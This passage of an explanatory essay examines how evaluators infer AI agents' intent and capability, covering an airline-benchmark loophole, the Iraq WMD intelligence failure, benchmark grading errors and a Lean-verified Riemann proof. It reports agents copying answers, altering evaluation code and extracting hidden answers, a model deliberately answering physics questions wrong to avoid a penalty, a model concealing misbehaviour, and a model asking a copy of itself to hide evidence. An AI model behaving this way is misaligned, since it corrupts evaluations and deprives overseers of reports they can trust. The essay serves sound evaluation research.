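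Anthropic described the behaviour in two documents, which agree on the facts and differ mainly in emphasis. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, but concedes that clever ways round a restriction could count elsewhere as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective. The *System Card* (2025), a longer report on the model's abilities and safety, says the model used a loophole that conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. It also credits the model with empathy, partly because the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning about a customer whose relative had died.

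Opus 4.5 probably understood the policy, because it acknowledged in its written reasoning that basic economy flights cannot be changed and then planned steps to get round this. Someone who saw only the failing mark might think it had misunderstood. Its goal is harder to infer. It may have been trying to respect the airline's wishes, taking the policy's wording as a complete statement of them, or trying to give the customer the new flights whatever the airline wished.

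If both kinds of agent would be equally likely to make the upgrade, it doesn't show which kind made it. Changing the instruction can help, because an agent that respects the airline's wishes should usually stop once the new instruction makes them clearer. The following probabilities are invented.

| What the agent does | If it respects the airline's wishes | If it disregards them | Odds in favour of respect |
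|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the upgrade under the original policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 to 1 |
| Stops when the policy states its purpose | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 |
| Carries on when the policy states its purpose | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 to 7 |

An evaluator who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would still be at 50% after the upgrade. The probability that the agent respects the airline's wishes would then rise to 75% if it stopped under the new policy, or fall to about 12% if it carried on.

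Anthropic rewrote the policy to say it was meant to prevent any route to a modification, including indirect ones, and reports that this stopped the behaviour. This is evidence that the agent does not disregard the airline. But Anthropic gives no rates or number of attempts, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly it tested this.

The new wording also made two changes at once, explaining the policy's purpose and prohibiting the upgrade route. An agent that follows only the letter of its instructions would stop too, perhaps also with probability 0.9, and the result would then not change the odds between following the letter and respecting the purpose. To distinguish the two, a tester could explain the purpose without prohibiting the route. For example, the policy could say that basic economy is cheap because customers give up the right to change their plans, and leave the rule on upgrades as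 it was. If an agent that respects the purpose would then refuse with probability 0.8, and one that follows only the letter with probability 0.2, a refusal would favour respect for the purpose by four to one.

The policy's purpose is also unclear. The airline is fictional, so the purpose is whatever the benchmark's designers had in mind. A real airline might be happy to sell an upgrade to a customer who would otherwise get nothing. It would probably be less happy if the agent upgraded the ticket, changed the flights and then downgraded the ticket again, since that upgrade serves only to get around the rule.

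The judgement about intent affected measured capability. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the tasks, including their treatment of loopholes, the scores rose to 87.8% and 77.4%, putting Opus 4.5 about ten points ahead. Loopholes may account for only part of this change, because Anthropic fixed other errors at the same time, and the still older Opus 4.1 gained almost as much as Opus 4.5, rising from 63% to 77.9%.

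Developers do not always find an explanation, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported conduct by its own agents that it could not satisfactorily explain.

### Iraq's evasions before 2003

Intelligence analysts can seldom change a foreign government's situation to see how it responds. For years before the 2003 American invasion, Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, and American analysts concluded that it was hiding weapons. Their October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman found that all of these judgements were wrong in *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of its report.

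According to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, Saddam Hussein had ordered the destruction of his chemical and biological weapons in 1991. He told only a few people, and his government did not document the destruction properly, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. He wanted the United Nations to lift its economic sanctions, but he also wanted his neighbours, especially Iran, to believe he still had the weapons. Full cooperation with the inspectors would have exposed his weakness.

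The analysts had good reason to be suspicious, because after the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought. The commission accepted that hidden weapons were a reasonable hypothesis at first, but found that analysts had come to presume the weapons existed, and that some then took evidence against this as further proof of concealment. For example, Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story".

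A calculation with invented figures shows what happens when analysts overlook a motive. Suppose Iraq either has weapons, has disarmed and is ready to prove it, or has disarmed but is bluffing that it hasn't. The chance that it obstructs inspectors is 90% if it has weapons or is bluffing, and 10% if it is ready to prove it has none. Inspectors who get in have a 50% chance of finding any weapons that exist.

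| Iraq | At first | After obstruction | After obstruction and an inspection that finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has weapons | 60% | 82% | 69% |
| Has disarmed and will prove it | 30% | 5% | 8% |
| Has disarmed and is bluffing | 10% | 14% | 23% |

Obstruction is equally likely with weapons or bluffing, so the odds of weapons to bluffing stay at six to one. An analyst who never considers bluffing gives weapons a probability of 67% at first, 95% after the obstruction, and still 90% after the inspection finds nothing.

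The commission reported that in 12 years the intelligence agencies produced no analysis of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. One senior intelligence officer said that publishing such an idea would have been hard, even as an exercise in arguing the other side. The commission doubted that considering the idea would have led analysts to the truth, but thought it would have warned policymakers of the range of possibilities. The example gives some support to the commission's doubt, since weapons remain the most likely explanation even when the analyst also considers bluffing.

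Iraq's conduct changed in the 1990s, but the change did not show which explanation was right. After Hussein Kamil, the official who had carried out the destruction, defected in 1995, Iraq released documents that it had long concealed. National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified records, quotes a 2006 CIA review finding that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995. However, the documents also proved that Iraq had lied before. Time quotes the review's observation that knowing somebody is an effective deceiver weighs heavily in analysts' later judgements. Iraq could have released the documents because it had decided to tell the whole truth or because it hoped to satisfy inspectors with part of it.

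The CIA review blamed analysts for concentrating on weapons, which mattered most to the United States, and thinking too little about what a paranoid dictatorship would want to protect. This resembles mirror-imaging. The Robb–Silberman commission rejected the charge that analysts had projected Western thinking onto Iraq, because other Arab governments and apparently Saddam's own generals had also believed in the weapons. This only partly answers the charge, because Saddam had deliberately encouraged his generals' belief, so they could have been wrong for a different reason than the Americans.

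Politics may also have played a part. The National Security Archive points to a British record from July 2002 in which the head of MI6 reported that Washington was fitting the intelligence to its policy. But the commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the analysts' assessments. Pressure in 2002 could not explain why analysts had assumed since the early 1990s that Saddam would keep his weapons, although it might help explain why officials presented that assumption so confidently.

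### Iraq's drones

Saddam did intend to resume work on banned weapons once sanctions ended, according to the Iraq Survey Group. The analysts were therefore partly right about his intentions, but wrong to infer from them that he already had such weapons. With Iraq's drones, they inferred intent from capability. They correctly judged that the aircraft had the range and payload to deliver biological weapons, and concluded that Iraq "probably intended" them for this. The survey group found that Iraq had developed them for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. An Iraqi officer explained that Iraq had lost many generals on helicopter reconnaissance flights during the war with Iran. Most American analysts had discounted reports that Iraq was looking for reconnaissance equipment.

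The October 2002 estimate also stated that Iraq's attempt to buy mapping software covering the United States "strongly" suggested an interest in using drones to attack American territory. The buyer said he had ordered the software by accident, as part of a package with autopilots. If he was telling the truth, the supplier's website should have offered the two together. A CIA analyst did not find that option on the site and concluded that he was lying. Further research showed that the version of the site he had used in early 2001 did include it.

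By then the agencies were already approving the estimate. Several CIA analysts wanted to weaken the word "strongly", but the Director of Central Intelligence did not hear their concerns until after the approval meeting, and he left the word in. On 7 October President Bush said in a speech that Iraq was exploring ways to use drones against the United States. In early March 2003, days before the invasion, the CIA told the chairman of the House intelligence committee that the order might have been a mistake.

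## Scoring AI agents from outcomes, logs and their own reports

CIA analysts could check the Iraqi buyer's story only after they found the version of the website he had used. Testers of AI agents can usually keep this kind of evidence, because software can record everything an agent reads, writes and does. Yet most benchmarks score each attempt only by its outcome.

An outcome grader accepts only the kind of solution its designer specified in advance, often a piece of text to match, a web page to reach or a record to find in a database. An agent that solves the task in another way fails, and one that produces the expected text without doing the work passes unless the designer foresaw the trick. Most graders can return only a pass or a fail, so they have no way to mark a strategy as unclear. A human commentator can admit to not following a move, as one did with AlphaGo's move 37.

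### From task to score

Errors can enter a score well before grading. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate websites and desktop programs through the screen, as a person would. The paper treats a score as the result of four stages: someone writes the task, software records the attempt, a grader marks it, and someone reports the total. The table adds a fifth stage, setting up the agent.

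| Stage | How the agent can look weaker than it is | How the agent can look stronger than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the task | The task is impossible or ambiguous | The answer is on a website the agent can visit |
| Setting up the agent | The agent lacks a tool it needs | The agent's instructions contain test answers |
| Recording the attempt | The log omits a screenshot that would prove success | The log omits the page from which the agent copied |
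| Grading | The grader rejects a solution nobody foresaw | The grader accepts empty or copied work |
| Reporting | Testers count every cheating attempt as a failure | Testers count every cheating attempt as a success |

The setup can affect an agent's score as much as the grader does. A language model acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions and returns the results of its actions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers improved performance on one cybersecurity benchmark by 10% just by installing software packages that the scaffold lacked. A scaffold can also inflate a score. In December 2025, researchers at Princeton withdrew one agent's results from their leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline*, a customer service benchmark, because its scaffold included examples from the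 test itself.

A language model plays the customer in that benchmark, and the choice of model also affects the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents' success rates on similar retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the simulated customer.

### Valid work marked as failure

In July 2026 Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts that graders had marked as fails, sampled across different agents from the public logs of five benchmarks. They used two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, to judge from each log, including the agent's reasoning and screenshots, whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 attempts without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 for which the models gave different verdicts or causes of failure, and 30 for which they agreed. A majority vote settled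 any disagreement between the groups, and the models' shared verdict stood for the other 46 attempts.

The agent had actually failed in 122 of the 150 attempts. In 16 (10.7%), it had completed the task but the grader wrongly marked it as a failure. In seven (4.7%), the task was broken, and in five, the log was inconclusive.

| Benchmark | Fails audited | Valid successes | Broken tasks | Unclear |
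|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office administration) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (questions to research online) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The benchmarks had different faults. WebArena's grader, which relies partly on matching text, failed an agent that had correctly picked out five posts recommending a single book. AssistantBench uses the live web, where one agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep programs out. An OSWorld task required agents to find the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

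Finding no wrong fails in WorkArena's sample of 24 is only limited evidence that its fails are correct. If 10% of them were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time. The overall figure is also uncertain because the reviewers disagreed. Among the 104 attempts that all of them reviewed, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. Dong and colleagues audited only fails, so they could not estimate how often graders accept invalid work.

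Grading errors can have a much larger effect on a strong agent. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results, given its code and data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed 35 of the 45 tasks (78%) on *CORE-Bench Hard*, the version listed on Princeton's leaderboard. The researcher Nicholas Carlini questioned the failures, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes the problems with the grading. The benchmark's designers had run each task three times and set the grader to accept answers within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation.

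Kapoor's team corrected the grading of eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset that was no longer online. Opus 4.5 then had 42 passes out of 44, or 95%, because only two of its ten original failures were genuine.

The best agents had scored about 20% when the team built CORE-Bench, and the errors were much less apparent then. A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really solves and f the chance that the grader rejects a valid solution. If the grader never accepts an invalid one, the share of fails that are wrong is

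p × f / (p × f + 1 − p).

With f at 10%, this gives the following results.

| Tasks the agent really solves | Share of its fails that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 66% |

The rate of 10.7% in the computer-use audit therefore applies to the agents in that sample. The same graders could be wrong about most of the runs they mark as failures for an agent that solves nearly every task.

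The scaffold affected Opus 4.5's score even more than the grading errors did. The model passed 42% of the tasks with the benchmark's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. The older Opus 4.1 did better with the benchmark's scaffold, passing 51% of the tasks compared with 42% using Claude Code. A tester who used the benchmark's scaffold for both models, which seems fair, would have ranked the older one higher.

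The evaluation group METR has also found errors in its scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long tasks take a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a post by METR, report that a scoring bug in METR's software tasks led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. METR's list of updates to its results does not mention the bug. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks and revised 53, mostly because they were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in that update, but METR also added 73 tasks, so the corrections may explain little of the rise. A mistake in the statistical model had led METR to overestimate recent models' time horizons,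 and fixing it in March lowered them by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

### Invalid work marked as success

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs and compared what they found with reports from testing organisations. Some agents asked to research a question on the web found the benchmark's own dataset and copied the answer. Others, asked to fix a bug, found the fix in the project's later history. One was supposed to reproduce a figure from a paper by running the paper's code, but read the accompanying text files instead. Agents have also altered the evaluation code so that it reported success.

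Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks. An idle agent can pass when the right response is to refuse the customer's request, because doing nothing leaves the database in the same state as a correct refusal.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to count misleading passes in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* An AI judge looked for evidence that a benchmark had exposed a shortcut, that the agent had used it, and that the grader had given credit for the result. The judge counted an empty submission that received credit, but not a case where the agent read a hidden file and used nothing from it. It found 431 misleading results in 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks.

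Of these, 331 came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where they made up two thirds of the 494 passes. Its questions are based on published papers, and the agent had mostly found the paper and copied the solution. The rate across all the other benchmarks was about 5%, and several had no misleading results. Neither rate is an estimate of how common shortcuts are in general, partly because Shao and colleagues had selected some of the logs for looking suspicious. The judge also missed nine of the 38 copied solutions in a set of 53 Frontier Science logs that people had labelled by hand, and it wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine ones.

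Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without a shortcut in only five cases. The shortcut raised the score by between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest increase came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. These cases show how much a shortcut can inflate a score, but five are too few to show how much it usually does.

Some shortcuts are hard to see even in the agent's code. In one test that Shao and colleagues constructed, the task was to work out from data which variables caused which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, but it mostly relied on the order instead of inferring causes from the data. A reviewer would have to know how the program generated the data to notice the shortcut.

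Whether a shortcut makes a pass invalid depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at fixing bugs. In 57% of them, the agent found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. A programmer at work would be sensible to do the same. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that a pass should count however the agent gets it, and they answer that a benchmark should predict how an agent will do elsewhere. Copying a fix shows that the agent can search, but it doesn't show much about how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

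The same distinction applies to code that passes its tests but that a project would reject. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which maintainers, the people who look after the software, would have rejected about half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench. Many of the problems concerned readability or the project's own standards. A solution with these problems may well fix the bug, so it is a fair pass in a test of bug fixing but a false positive in a test of whether the agent can do a maintainer's job.

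Testers who catch every shortcut still have to decide how to count it. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
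|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these three numbers is a good measure of capability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate an agent that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that the agent could have. Excluding these attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, and instead relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Some of those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

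### When wrong verdicts cancel out

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and the grader passes 600. If the rate from the computer-use audit applies, about 43 of the 400 attempts marked as failures are valid successes. No general rate exists for invalid passes, so suppose 10% of the 600 passes, or 60, are invalid.

| | Marked as a pass | Marked as a fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid success | 540 | 43 | 583 |
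| No valid success | 60 | 357 | 417 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The grader made 103 mistakes, but correcting them lowers the score only from 60% to 58.3%. The original score is close enough for judging the agent's overall success rate, but anyone using the grades to decide which tasks to give the agent would be wrong about one task in ten.

Correcting only one kind of mistake would make this score less accurate. Reviewing only the fails would raise it to 64.3%, six points too high, and reviewing only the passes would lower it to 54%, more than four points too low. Kapoor describes a careful review of the answers that CORE-Bench's grader had rejected, but no such review of those it had accepted, so Opus 4.5's score of 95% could be slightly too high.

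The errors may not cancel out. If two thirds of the passes were invalid, as on Frontier Science, the agent's true score would be about 24%. Two agents that both score 60% could also have very different true scores. One that often finds unusual solutions might have 100 valid successes rejected and ten invalid results accepted, for a true score of 69%. One that prefers shortcuts might have these numbers reversed, for a true score of 51%. As with ranking chess champions using a weaker engine, the order is reliable only if the errors affect both agents about equally.

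### Reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers can find these errors only by analysing logs, and they offer four principles for doing so. Testers should begin by deciding what they want to learn from the logs, because that determines how much evidence they need. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a programming agent sometimes deletes databases, but measuring how much a habit lowers an agent's success rate requires labels with known error rates.

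The logs must also contain enough information to judge the agent. An evaluator who can't see an agent's instructions can't tell whether it broke the rules. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their logs, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

Next, the tester writes explicit conditions for applying each label and checks the resulting labels against human judgements, preferably on logs that were not used to draft the conditions. Finally, the tester compares the labels with the outcomes. If nearly all the cheating happened in attempts that failed anyway, it did little to inflate the score.

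Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to the airline tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark in which Opus 4.5 upgraded tickets to get around a rule. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that more capable agents failed relatively more often, and used these tasks to develop their conditions. AI judges read the logs, then people checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

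They then recalculated how often 13 models could pass a task five times out of five. The average rose from 20.8% of all 50 tasks (10.4 tasks) to 40.0% of the 25 sound ones (10.0 tasks). The agents had almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently, so removing those tasks halved the total but barely changed the number of successes. The higher figure is a better estimate of how the agents handle a properly written task, but it does not show that they had solved the faulty ones without getting credit.

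In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models had similar scores, so an airline comparing only scores would have missed this difference.

Critics object that testers usually need AI models to read so many logs, and that these models need evaluating too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. Their results support this only in part. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine. People disagreed too, with an independent review by Amazon researchers reaching a different verdict on nine of the 50 tasks. AI judges are therefore useful for deciding which logs people should read, but a tester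 who deleted every task that GPT-5 flagged would have lost almost half of the sound ones.

METR uses models and keyword searches to flag attempts that may involve cheating, and several people then review them. An evaluation of about a thousand attempts typically takes one to two weeks, including setup and repairs. As the result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows, reviewers can establish from a log that an agent cheated and still not know whether it could have succeeded honestly.

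### Reasoning that a reader can follow

Testers can see some of what they look for in an agent's actions. If the agent downloads the answer, the log will contain the request. Other things appear only in its written reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's model o3, which wrote that it should answer physics questions wrong on purpose because doing too well would lead to a penalty. A reader who saw only the wrong answers would conclude that the model was bad at physics.

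In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) define two properties that make written reasoning useful to a reader. Legibility is whether the person who set the task can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step that person would need to reach the same final output. An AI model scores each property from 0 to 4. Reasoning in a language that the person did not use scores 0 for legibility but can score 4 for coverage, since a translation would supply all the steps. A clear sentence that only says the model will solve the problem can score 4 for legibility but scores 0 for coverage.

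They scored only correct answers to hard questions, because a model can answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning, and a failed attempt may be confusing only because the model was confused. To test the scoring, they deliberately damaged good reasoning. Putting it into code lowered the legibility score, and deleting an important step lowered the coverage score. The five models they tested in 2025 all averaged at least 95% of the maximum score for both legibility and coverage.

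High scores do not guarantee that the reasoning describes how the model found its answer. An agent that copied a derivation from a paper could present every step clearly and score 4 on both. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their method does not test models that are trying to mislead the reader. High scores from 2025 are weak evidence about current models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

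The absence of suspicious reasoning in a log is good evidence only if a reader would probably have noticed such reasoning had it been there. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

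### What agents report about their own work

Someone without time to read an agent's log may rely on the agent's own report of what it did. Suppose an agent invents a method of training AI and falsely reports that the method works as well as the best one designed by humans. A reader who has only the report may believe it and overestimate the agent. A tester can correct the claim by running both methods and measuring the gains.

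An agent that overstates a result may not intend to deceive, since people also overrate their own work. But METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that in one incident OpenAI described, a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat an agent's report as independent evidence. The report is most useful when it points to something others can check without trusting the agent, such as a machine-checked proof.

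Research rarely comes with such a check, so evaluators often have to rely on experts. People who have already worked on a question are well placed to judge an agent's answer, but like the designer of an automatic grader, they have their own solutions in mind and may reject a sound answer that differs from theirs.

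## Judging by results when the method cannot be followed

An evaluator can avoid favouring familiar solutions by ignoring the method and judging only the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, explained why this can work in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the next turn, but you can predict that you will arrive. Similarly, a spectator watching Kasparov play a casual player can't predict his next move but can be nearly certain that he will win.

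Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to show what the spectator knows about Kasparov. Suppose the spectator gives a probability to every move Kasparov might make, and a machine picks moves at random with those probabilities. The machine is as hard to predict as Kasparov but plays much worse. If the spectator unknowingly gives blunders a 5% chance in each position, the machine will get through 40 moves without a blunder only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). Kasparov avoids those moves because he sees what is wrong with them, and the spectator knows he can do this even without being able to do it.

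This argument goes from an agent's strength to its results, but an evaluator usually has the results and wants to know the strength. To infer strength from results, the evaluator has to know the agent's goal, be able to check whether the agent reached it, and see enough trials of enough different kinds. If your friend was driving you to the railway station, you can't judge their driving by your failure to reach the airport. And a friend who has only driven you to the airport at night, on empty roads, may still get stuck in morning traffic.

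### How often luck produces a good record

The number of trials needed depends on how easily an unskilled agent could succeed. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The table shows how often it will get at least 80% right.

| Record | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing | Expected number among 1,000 guessers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right out of 10 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 16 right out of 20 | 0.6% | 6 |
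| 40 right out of 50 | 0.001% | 0.01 |

The last column matters because people mostly hear about the forecasters who did well. If 1,000 people each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. John McCone's correct warning about Soviet missiles in Cuba was a single yes-or-no judgement, so by itself it is very weak evidence that he was a better forecaster than the analysts.

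These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Ten forecasts that all depend on who wins one election are closer to one trial than to ten.

A single success can be enough to show that an agent is capable if luck had practically no chance of producing it, as with a long and valid mathematical proof.

### A proof in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

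On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. He published no paper, only 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean, about 17 million lines. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) calculates that reading them would take one person more than 13 working years. Alpöge had also produced a version in ordinary language but thought it too unreadable to post. He first said it was over 250,000 pages long, but according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he later called that figure a joke, and the real length is 60,000 pages.

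With a proof assistant such as Lean, nobody has to read the whole proof to find out whether the theorem is true. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found.

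But the kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean with a, b and c as natural numbers and leave out the requirement that they be positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false, although Lean would accept it as well-formed. An error that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous, because the misstated version of a famous theorem could be trivial to prove.

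Checking a statement can take a lot of work because it includes checking every definition the statement uses. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of code define the objects in the theorem's statement, and when Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. In other cases, the code proves less than the accompanying paper does. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think so.

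The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because Mathlib, Lean's community library, already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. Alpöge's code proves that statement. The day after his announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The table combines their checks with those of Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist who tested the code on his university's servers and described the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

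| What to check | What could go wrong | What the checkers found |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | The code proves a different or easier theorem | Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement |
| Compilation | Files are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled the code without errors |
| Axioms | An extra axiom assumes what the proof should establish | The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
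| Kernel | A bug lets a false proof through | Lean's kernel and several independently written ones accepted the proof |

The last row needed attention because AI models had found bugs in Lean's kernel earlier in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. He still created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

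That guarantee has limits. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision, that the official Lean kernel checked the proof, and that the proof assumes a version of set theory is consistent. Con-leche therefore offers little reassurance to a sceptic who distrusts both Claude and the official kernel. Stronger evidence comes from nanoda, an older kernel written by another author in another programming language, which checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the proof depends on and found no errors. To pass, a false proof would have had to exploit a bug in each of these programs.

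Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It also passed Rubinstein's checks. He is also writing a guide for human readers, which was 265 pages long by 22 November but assumed 13 of the argument's main steps without proving them.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

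Some people deny that this is a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem that they can check for themselves, without taking anybody's word for it. To check a proof, they say, readers must be able to grasp its ideas and discuss them with others, which nobody can do with 17 million lines of code. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg took a similar view a year before the announcement. Cutts quotes him as saying that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a proof, and that he would not care that it existed.

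De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians trust one another outside their own fields. They care that a reader could check the proof in principle. But people can check Alpöge's code in principle too, by running it through a kernel they have read or written themselves. In practice this takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores. But checking a difficult paper by hand takes years of training, which is at least as hard to get as a large computer.

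Truth and understanding are both valuable, and a proof can supply one without the other. The mathematician Thomas Hales writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. Alpöge's code already serves that purpose, but it does not yet help people who want to know why the primes behave as they do. Buzzard accepts that the theorem is true and asks for an explanation when he says "we don't even know why the theorem is true", a remark McBurnett quotes in *After the heroes* (2026). McBurnett also cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his field to give less credit for generating proofs and more for "digesting" them, which means explaining, reviewing and simplifying them.

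Being readable does not make a proof correct either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, so the case does not show which method is better, but his proof was less reliable than Alpöge's even though it was easier to read.

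An evaluator of capability can leave this dispute over what to call the code to the mathematicians. The kernels' check settles whether Claude and Alpöge could establish the theorem.

### What the proof says about Claude

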